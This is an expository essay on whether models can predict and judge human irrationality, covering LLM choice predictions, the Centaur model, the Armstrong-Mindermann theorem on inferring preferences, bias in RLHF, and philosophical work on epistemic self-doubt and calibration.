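The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Rankings derived from this formula in two ways each had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings, so people interpret each other's choices almost exactly as if the chooser were rational. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlation was 0.87.

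Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might learn how people expect others to behave instead of how people actually behave. Editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from, and raters may reward answers that fit their idea of how people act. They also cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which found that people predict that others will be closer to risk-neutral (choosing by expected value alone) than they are themselves.

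This explanation is plausible, but the candy experiment supports it only indirectly. One can consistently expect people to pick the candy they like and to misjudge a gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict the choices in choices13k, so their data can't be used to tell whether GPT-4o's predictions resemble human ones. A simpler explanation for the gambling results is that a model told to think step by step does the obvious calculation and gives the result as the person's choice. The five models also date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

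### Training a model on human choices

Records of human choices contain information that these models did not use. Liu and colleagues note that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz had earlier fine-tuned a language model on choices13k, and that the fine-tuned model predicted people's choices about as well as simple machine-learning models designed for the task.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the approach to much of experimental psychology. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, the choices and any feedback. They then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original weights unchanged and trained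 a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of participants' responses, not on its predictions of the rest of the text.

Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the probability *p* it gave to the choice that a participant actually made, averaged over *n* responses:

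score = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

A lower score is better. A model that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that gives a 50% probability to every choice people actually made scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama model and with models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
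| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one experiment.

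The other tests used experiments that were missing from the training data. In one, participants looked for treasure by choosing between magic carpets, whereas the training data included the same kind of task with a story about spaceships. In another, participants chose repeatedly among three slot machines with unknown payouts. The training data included versions with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's large lead here is partly due to the poor performance of the specialised model, which Binz and colleagues had fitted to a two-machine task. That model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options.

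Centaur's results show that human choices are considerably more predictable than a general-purpose model's answers suggest. They are less informative about departures from rationality, because the score averages over all choices, including the many in which people do the sensible thing. A model could therefore improve its score without getting better at predicting mistakes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the related criticism that Binz and colleagues did not severely test whether Centaur reproduces the specific effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart.

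### What did Centaur learn?

Some of Centaur's behaviour is plainly not human. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 news story in Science, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, the researchers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

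These failures matter because limited memory and time are central to bounded rationality. Someone may choose badly because they have forgotten a slot machine's earlier results. Centaur has no such memory limit, so it must learn the resulting choices as patterns, and it may predict wrongly in a new experiment where the limit has a different effect. Asking Centaur to produce a reaction time, however, differs from what Binz and colleagues tested. They estimated how long people took to respond from how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the possible choices. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's probabilities.

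Centaur may also be taking a shortcut. People's choices in an experiment form sequences, and someone who has pressed the same key five times may be likely to press it again. A model could use such habits to predict choices without processing the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage came from these sequences. It did better than specialised models even when the researchers gave it no task, but worse on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

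Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had best captured human behaviour. One was a game in which participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and learn from the points they receive. The researchers changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each tree, choice and result.
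- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the participant pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.

Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it saw only the keys. But it always did significantly worse than with the original text, so it was using some of the information the researchers removed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

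The misleading instruction is weak evidence for that conclusion. The participants never saw the instruction to press J, and the text showed them pressing other keys. If the aim is to predict what a participant does next, ignoring the instruction is correct. Deleting the instructions is not decisive either, because the remaining text about trees and points reveals much of the task. The test with only the keys is stronger evidence, because nothing in it could reveal what the person was deciding, so Centaur's success there must come from habits in the sequence.

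Binz and colleagues had run a test that limits how much the shortcut can explain. They had Centaur play a two-machine slot game by itself, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. It earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 that people earned, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. A model that only continued sequences of key presses would not be expected to respond to the payouts in this way. Given all these tests, Centaur most likely uses both the task and the habits, in proportions that vary between experiments.

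### Predicting a choice and judging it mistaken

Predicting human choices, even perfectly, is not enough to identify which ones were mistakes. Centaur is trained to assign a high probability to whatever the participant did, and its training objective doesn't include whether the choice was an error.

A case study by Binz and colleagues illustrates the gap. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation of the choices. In this explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because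 a more reliable expert liked it. A revised formula that blended the two strategies fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

This is a useful discovery about how people choose, but it doesn't show whether they chose badly. Suppose the best expert favours one product, two weaker experts favour the other, and the fourth expert rates them equally. One product really is better, neither is more likely to be so beforehand, and the experts make independent errors. If the best expert is right 90% of the time and the weaker two are right 70% and 60% of the time, the odds in favour of the best expert's product are:

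(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ [(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.6 / 0.4)] = 9 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.6

That is a probability of about 72%, so it is right to follow the best expert. If that expert were right only 75% of the time, the probability would fall to about 46%, and the same choice would be a mistake. Centaur could predict the choice equally well in both cases. Whether the choice is right depends on how reliable the experts are and on the rules of probability, and neither can be inferred from the fact that people made it.

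The gambles in choices13k have a similar problem. According to the prompts that Liu and colleagues gave their models, a participant received 10% of one reward as a bonus, but a negative reward meant no bonus. In a choice between $10 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $100, the certain $10 has the higher expected value, since the gamble's is zero. But it pays a bonus of $1, while the gamble pays an average bonus of $5. A participant who gambled would count as departing from expected value, even though gambling paid more on average. Some of the apparent irrationality in the data may therefore be a sensible response to the payment rule.

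Chess shows the difference between predicting a move and judging it to be a mistake. A model that has learned from amateur games might predict that most beginners will capture a particular pawn. A strong chess engine can identify the capture as a blunder because it loses the queen. That verdict depends on the rules of chess and the aim of winning, rather than on what players usually do. When a choice depends on what the person wants, no such engine is available, and a formal proof shows that predictions of people's choices, however accurate, cannot replace one.

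## Can behaviour alone show what is a mistake and what is a preference?

Suppose someone buys a $2 lottery ticket every week, and the average ticket pays back $1. They may enjoy the thrill and think it is worth the cost. They may want only the money and overestimate their chance of winning. They may even want to become poorer, which buying tickets helps them do. Each explanation fits the same purchases, so even predicting the purchases perfectly doesn't show which one is true. Someone who wants to help the buyer needs to know, because a buyer who enjoys the thrill needs no advice, one who overestimates their chances should see the odds, and one who wants to become poorer would prefer a ticket that loses more money on average.

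Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what someone wants from how they act. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this task has no unique solution unless the observer assumes something about how the person's wants lead to their actions.

### Every preference fits every behaviour

Their proof uses three objects. A reward function R describes what a person wants by giving a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A policy π describes what the person would do in every situation. A planner p connects the two by turning a reward function into a policy:

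p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A perfectly rational planner picks the actions that bring the most total reward, while a biased one picks something else. The observer has to work out both p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π and the environment perfectly, so observing more behaviour can't help.

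They then show that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. In the lottery case, this planner describes a person who would buy a ticket every week no matter what they wanted. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour, which they call degenerate:

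- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless. The player wants nothing and buys tickets anyway.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The player wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The player hates buying tickets and always does what they hate most.

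The last pair is the second with both signs reversed, and reversing both signs in any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be poorer and chooses well buys the same tickets as someone who wants to be richer and always chooses as badly as possible.

An assistant that has to act on such evidence can do a lot of damage. Its regret is the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward that its own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as regret can ever be:

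max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

A person's behaviour fits both a reward function R and its negative, −R, so an observer can't rule out either from behaviour alone. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns 0 and the assistant's policy earns 7, so its regret is 3. Under −R the best policy earns 0 and the assistant's earns −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whatever policy the assistant follows, so its regret must be at least 5 under one of the two reward functions.

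### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Applying p to R gives π, so any pair that fits the behaviour fully specifies it and can't be much simpler than π itself. But each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, such as a loop that finds the highest number, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing the signs of both p and R also takes only a few lines, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

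The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. A description of a realistic planner has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair needs none of this detail. They also argue that other measures of simplicity, including those that count a program's running time, have the same problem.

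The argument depends on the programming language. In a language that represents the true pair by the single symbol 0, that pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs add only a little to a program's length. This comes close to assuming the result, but the assumption is modest because ordinary programming languages can express all of these steps briefly.

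Another objection is that even small differences in length can matter. Suppose the shortest program for the player's behaviour writes out their real planner and reward function and applies one to the other. Each degenerate pair would then contain that program plus some extra code. A standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits would make the true pair about a million times more probable. But this assumes that a person consists of a planner and a reward function, and the shortest description of a brain may contain neither. A 20-bit difference is also so small that switching to another ordinary programming language could reverse the order. The proof therefore shows that nobody can rely on simplicity to find the right answer, though not that simplicity always favours a wrong one.

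### The assumptions people already make

People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share some premises that they did not learn from observation. They call these premises normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a mistake and what as a real preference.

In the lottery case, the obvious test is to tell the player the odds. If they stop buying tickets, most people would say that they had misjudged their chances, and if they carry on, that they enjoy playing. But this assumes that people believe accurate information and act on it. A player who still misjudged their chances after hearing the odds would also carry on. Asking the player why they buy tickets has a similar problem, because their answer is also behaviour. It is evidence of what they want only if they know what they want and report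 it honestly.

People's own judgements about what is rational are not stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

Looking inside the decision-maker can provide evidence that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong, but Bob has played so confidently that he may hold the one hand that beats it. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimated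 her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, the observer would have to assume that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

### Treating bias as noise

Developers who train language models on human feedback make a normative assumption too, namely that raters tend to prefer the better answer. The usual formula, the Boltzmann model, is the one psychologists use for noisy choices between bags of candy, with an added parameter β. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then:

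P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β controls how consistently raters choose the better answer. If answer 1 is better by one point, they choose it 50% of the time when β is 0 and 95% when β is 3. Training finds the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable.

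This works well if raters make random slips, but not if they share a bias. Suppose three out of four raters prefer the mistaken answer to the Linda problem. The formula fits their choices when β times the difference in reward equals ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 1, the mistaken answer's reward is 1.1 points higher than the correct one's. If the developer assumes noisier raters and sets β to 0.1, it is 11 points higher. No positive β makes it lower, because in this model raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one. The model cannot represent a shared bias, so the bias ends up in the rewards as if it were a preference.

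Only a negative β would reverse which answer counts as better. Such a β describes raters who tend to pick the worse answer, and it fits the data just as well if every reward also changes sign. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Developers choose a positive β because they believe people are more often right than wrong, which the ratings alone can't confirm.

A wrong model of the person can cause serious errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two results. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that the Boltzmann model reliably leads to the right behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Joey Hong and colleagues showed that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a tiny error in the model of the person can cause an enormous error in the inferred rewards.

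### Modelling the mistakes

One remedy is to build known biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences and certain biases together. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which people put too much weight on immediate rewards. In a common formula, a reward of size *A* that arrives in *d* days has a present value of *A* / (1 + *hd*), where *h* measures impatience.

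Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If *h* is 0.2, then $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 now, which is less than $100. When both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the $110 is worth $15.28 now and the $100 is worth $14.29, so the person prefers the larger amount. The formula explains both choices without supposing that the person's liking for money has changed. But it doesn't show which choice an assistant should respect, so calling the impatient choice the mistake is a further assumption, even if most people would accept it.

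Other researchers assume that mistakes fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can do almost as well as the viewer by always treating the latest choice as the favourite. However, no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes the other genres. The observer can recover this too if the viewer is a Boltzmann learner whose estimates approach the truth. Neither assumption covers a lottery player who keeps misjudging the odds for life.

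Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer rewards from behaviour, so they don't have to describe the planner. The network learns from examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the person was pursuing. In simulated robot tasks, this worked even when the demonstrations were very poor. However, new behaviour must resemble the training examples, and someone must supply the true rewards for those examples. To use the method on the lottery player, a researcher would first need a group of players whose real reasons for buying tickets were known.

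### Giving less weight to suspect judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann model but give each comparison its own β. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set:

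β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and *k* controls how sharply β falls as D rises. If *k* is 10 and θ is 0.5, β is about 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and about 0.02 for one with D = 0.9. At the start of training, when both answers have the same score, each comparison influences the scores in proportion to its β. Three biased raters would then have a combined weight of about 0.06, compared with 0.98 for one rater who chose correctly.

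The judge assesses the chosen answer instead of the question, so a rater who solves the Linda problem keeps almost full weight. In a test where β depended only on how likely the question was to cause bias, the benefit disappeared.

Horter and colleagues used two datasets. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 test cases on 30 biases, of which they used 29. They simulated preferences without human raters by pairing each correct answer with a biased one and, in the main experiment, marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. They then trained Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on these preferences. The table shows the model's accuracy on CogBias after training with different mixtures of labels. Its accuracy before this training was 42.4%.

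| Biased labels per correct label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β and mostly biased labels, the model learned to give the biased answer almost every time. Adjusting β largely prevented this. On BRU, accuracy was 49.2% with the adjusted β and about 10% with a fixed one, but guessing between two answers would score 50%. The model did 8.3 percentage points better than before training, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. So on BRU, adjusting β stopped the model from learning the biases, but there is little evidence that it improved the model's reasoning.

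How well the method works depends on the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, the judge was more than 85% accurate for 21 biases, and for all of these the method's accuracy rose by more than 80 points compared with a fixed β. For four biases, the judge did little better than guess, and the method's accuracy rose by at most one point. For some biases, the judge at first tended to pick the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. They also used answers already marked as correct or biased to choose *k* and θ. The standard for what counts as a mistake therefore came partly from outside the raters' choices, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

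Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the right answer follows from logic. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, another of the biases in BRU, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. Someone who finishes a dull book because they paid for it may be making a mistake, or they may dislike waste.

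### Testing people instead of watching them

An observer can also intervene and see how a person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this can reveal a bias that observation alone can't. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but may misperceive the results. The observer sees which machines the user plays, but not whether the user wins.

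In one version, the misperception is constant. The user perceives a win as a win with probability *u*, and a loss as a win with probability *v*. A machine that pays out with probability μ then seems to pay out with probability:

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If *u* is 0.75 and *v* is 0.15, a machine that pays out 60% of the time seems to a biased user to pay out 51% of the time. An unbiased user whose machine really pays out 51% of the time would behave the same way. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however long they watch. An observer who also saw the real payouts could tell.

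In the other version, the user has confirmation bias, so the more they trust a machine, the more likely they are to perceive a loss as a win. The observer can expose this bias by rigging the machine so that the user loses. Suppose a user first believes that a machine pays out 83% of the time, about as confidently as if they had played it six times. After 16 forced losses, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 23%, and they will probably switch machines. A user who perceived every loss as a win now estimates 95% and keeps playing. In simulations, the observer could identify the biased user with 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds if it could make the user stay at the machine, and after 27 if it could not.

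The simulated user was extremely biased, at first correctly perceiving fewer than three losses in 10,000. When the user began by correctly perceiving about one loss in nine, the observer who could not make the user stay failed to reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds. Rigging the machine also does not help if the misperception is constant and the user never mistakes a loss for a win, because biased and unbiased users still behave identically. Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people. They say that even 16 forced failures would be too disruptive in practice, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

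Interventions can also create misleading evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting purchases that they like the products.

The success with confirmation bias does not contradict the theorem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the policy already includes what the person would do if someone rigged the machine, so an intervention adds no information. Biechy and colleagues succeed because they assume that the user wants payouts and chooses between machines by a known method. A lottery player who keeps buying tickets after a long losing streak might have confirmation bias or might enjoy playing, but their model does not allow for the second explanation.

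### Acting without an answer

Sometimes an adviser can act sensibly without knowing which explanation is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option *x* with the smallest worst-case loss L over the set F of reward functions that fit the evidence:

min_x max_{R ∈ F} L(R, x)

Suppose an adviser can leave the lottery player alone, show them the odds or block the purchase. If the player enjoys the thrill, the losses from these options might be 0, 1 and 10. If the player wants only money and misjudges the odds, the losses might be 8, 1 and 2. The worst-case losses are then 8, 1 and 10, so the adviser should show the player the odds.

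This works because the adviser considered only two explanations. If F contained every reward function the theorem allows, the half-maximal bound would apply again, and every option would have a very bad worst case. Lazzati and Metelli keep F smaller by making assumptions about the person, for example that the person acts optimally or falls short of the best result by at most a fixed amount.

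## Can any reasoner judge its own reasoning?

An observer who judges other people's choices has to assume something about what counts as a mistake. A reasoner judging its own thinking must also use the faculties it is testing. Immanuel Kant made this self-examination the central project of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which he compared to a court where reason would examine its own claims and find the limits of its knowledge.

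### Testing a faculty by using it

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove reason reliable was like asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar will both say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the modern debate to William Alston, who named the problem epistemic circularity. He considered testing sense perception by collecting many beliefs that came from it, counting how many were true, and concluding that perception is usually right. But you have to use perception again to check whether those beliefs were true. Nobody would accept the argument's premises without already trusting perception, even though the conclusion isn't one of those premises.

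Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge shows the problem with a reasoner using its own judgments to check its reliability. Roxanne trusts her gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time it reads "full", she notes the reading and, because she believes it, also notes that the tank is full. After many such notes, the gauge has a perfect record, but a gauge stuck on "full" would have the same record.

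*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) defines an argument that a source is reliable as circular for a particular thinker if they could not have justified its premises without that source. Roxanne can avoid this circularity by dipping a stick into the tank, which checks the gauge without relying on it. No such independent check exists for perception, memory or reasoning as a whole, because every check relies on them.

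Alston accepted that such arguments can justify a belief. He thought a belief is justified if it rests on an adequate ground, even if the believer can't show that the ground is adequate. So if perception is reliable, its track record can justify trusting it. But he conceded that this doesn't help anyone find out whether perception is reliable, since a crystal-ball gazer could make the same conditional claim. Richard Fumerton replied that any theory of knowledge that permits such arguments must be false. A stricter theory would require proof that a source is reliable before we learn anything from it, but then we would need another source to show that it is reliable, and we would eventually run out of sources.

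A reasoner can still discover some of its faults without an outside standard. If it gives two contradictory answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the reasoner could be making the same mistake each time.

### The pilot and the altimeter

People more often need to check a single judgement than all their faculties at once. They may be tired, for example, or have a poor record on similar questions. Philosophers call such reasons for doubt higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's "rational capacities, epistemic performance, or evidential situation".

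In the standard example, a pilot in a small plane calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport 50 miles beyond her planned destination. She then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, thin air can cause hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs judgement and that people rarely notice in themselves at first. Suppose her calculation was correct and her mind was clear. Should she still be confident that she has enough fuel?

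The altimeter provides no information about the fuel. A colleague on the ground who had done the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to change their mind. But if the pilot saw fuel leaking from the tank, both should change their minds.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people who get evidence that their reasoning is impaired should lower their confidence, even if they reasoned perfectly. In one of his examples, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time. If the other 20% nearly always succeed, the volunteer's answer has only about a 20% chance of being right. Feeling certain is no help, because people affected by the drug also feel normal and very sure of their answers. If the volunteer happens to be immune, this evidence is misleading,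 but a good reasoner follows misleading evidence when there is no sign that it misleads. Christensen admits that, as a result, the volunteer may fully understand a valid argument and yet be unable to believe its conclusion.

Other philosophers think the pilot should keep her belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that a rule of reasoning does not stop applying just because someone has evidence of having broken it. On their view, the pilot ought to believe her conclusion because the fuel readings support it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any fully general rule could determine how much people should lower their confidence when they have evidence of their own errors. For example, a rule might require the pilot to believe what her evidence supports unless she has signs of impairment, and to lower her confidence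 if she does. But she might also get evidence that she had misapplied this rule, and she would need another rule for that case.

Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who keeps her belief ends up in a strange position. The pilot thinks that she has enough fuel but also that her evidence may not support this, so if she is right, she must have been lucky. And if hypoxia made her ignore the altimeter, she should be glad of the hypoxia.

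Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe another case that helps to explain the disagreement. Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, which supports Anton's. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that both should be 60% confident in *Anton's* conclusion. Someone who knew which conclusion the evidence supported could judge them by this standard, but Ana can't follow it, because she doesn't know that Anton reasoned correctly.

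Weatherson's advice has the same weakness. It correctly describes what a clear-headed pilot has done well, but a hypoxic pilot with a wrong answer would also believe she was following it. To be useful to someone in doubt, a rule has to depend on things they can find out, such as the plane's altitude and how often pilots make mistakes at that height.

### Revising confidence by track record

*Second guessing* (Roush, 2009) develops a rule of this kind. It treats a person's confidence like an instrument reading and corrects it according to how accurate that person's confidence has been in the past.

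Suppose a weather forecaster looks up all the days on which she was 90% confident of rain, and finds that it rained on 70% of them. Today she is 90% confident again. Roush's rule is:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Here *q* is the claim that it will rain, P is the forecaster's confidence and PR is the objective probability. If *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.7, she should lower her confidence to 70%.

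The argument for the rule has two steps. If rain has a 70% chance whenever her confidence is 90%, and her confidence is 90% today, then rain has a 70% chance today. David Lewis's Principal Principle then requires her confidence to match what she takes the objective chance to be.

Her reading of the weather still matters, because it determines which correction applies. If it rained on 65% of the days when she was 60% confident, she should *raise* her confidence on those days. The rule also works for Ana, who only has to know how often she is right, not which conclusion the evidence supports.

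Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are, and applies it to hypoxia. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 25% chance that she is impaired. If her calculations are right 98% of the time when her mind is clear and 50% of the time when it isn't, her confidence should be:

0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.86

If she then clips an oximeter to her finger and it shows normal oxygen, she can go back to nearly 98%.

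This kind of self-doubt is hard to express in standard probability theory. Suppose the forecaster is 90% confident of rain and knows this for certain. She must then give the same probability to "I am 90% confident of rain and it stays dry" as she gives to "it stays dry", which is 10%. She can't consistently put it at 30%, however bad her record is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites a related 1982 result by A. P. Dawid, that a forecaster who obeys the rules of probability must not revise her forecasts merely because a finite record suggests they are badly calibrated.

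Roush avoids this by treating the forecaster's confidence and the objective chance as separate quantities, and by allowing her to be slightly unsure how confident she is. She can then consistently believe that she is 90% confident of rain and that the chance of rain is lower, although she violates Lewis's principle until she revises. Philosophers still dispute how much depends on such repairs. Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst argue that almost all evidence is partly higher-order. A speaker at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting, observed that if they are right, any failure of the standard rules here would affect almost every case.

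### Does the correction need correcting?

The forecaster's new figure of 70% is also a judgement, but it does not need a correction of its own. It is already based on how often it rained on days when her first impression was 90%, as it was today. Suppose it rained on only 60% of the days when her first impression was 70%. She should not lower today's forecast to 60%, because today her first impression was 90%.

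But her record might be misleading. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that every estimate of our own reliability brings a new doubt about that estimate, then a doubt about that doubt, until nothing is left of the original probability.

Such doubts need not lower a probability. If the forecaster thinks her true success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, her best estimate is still 70%. Even if every doubt did lower it, the total reduction could be small. If successive doubts remove a tenth of her confidence, then a hundredth of what remains, then a thousandth and so on, her confidence never falls below 89% of its original level. Millican's more basic objection, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, is that reason does not oblige anyone to keep repeating the check. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, think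 it takes close attention to detail to establish whether Hume's argument raises a sceptical problem at all. The forecaster can stop once she has used everything she knows about her reliability, because another round adds no information.

Having too few past judgments is a more serious limit. If she has said she was 90% sure only 20 times and been right 14 times, her long-run accuracy at that confidence level could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

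She also has to decide which past days to count. Suppose she has said 90% on 200 days, and it rained on 140 of them. Of the 200, it rained on 85% of the winter days but only 50% of the days with an easterly wind. Today is a winter day with an easterly wind, and her record contains just six of those. The full record is large but consists mostly of days unlike today, while the six similar days provide very little data. Roush's rule does not determine which group to use. She must judge which features of the weather matter, and that is part of the skill she is trying to test.

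More data reduces this problem but does not remove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own calibration. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of questions far more quickly, but they too must decide which questions resemble the ones it will be asked. Past results are a poor guide to kinds of cases they don't include.

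### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

A track record can only make reliability probable. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted something stronger, a proof by simple and uncontroversial methods that mathematics would never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that such a proof was impossible for any system of the kind Hilbert had in mind.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel proved, in his second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that claims about what the system can prove became claims about whole numbers, which the system can express.

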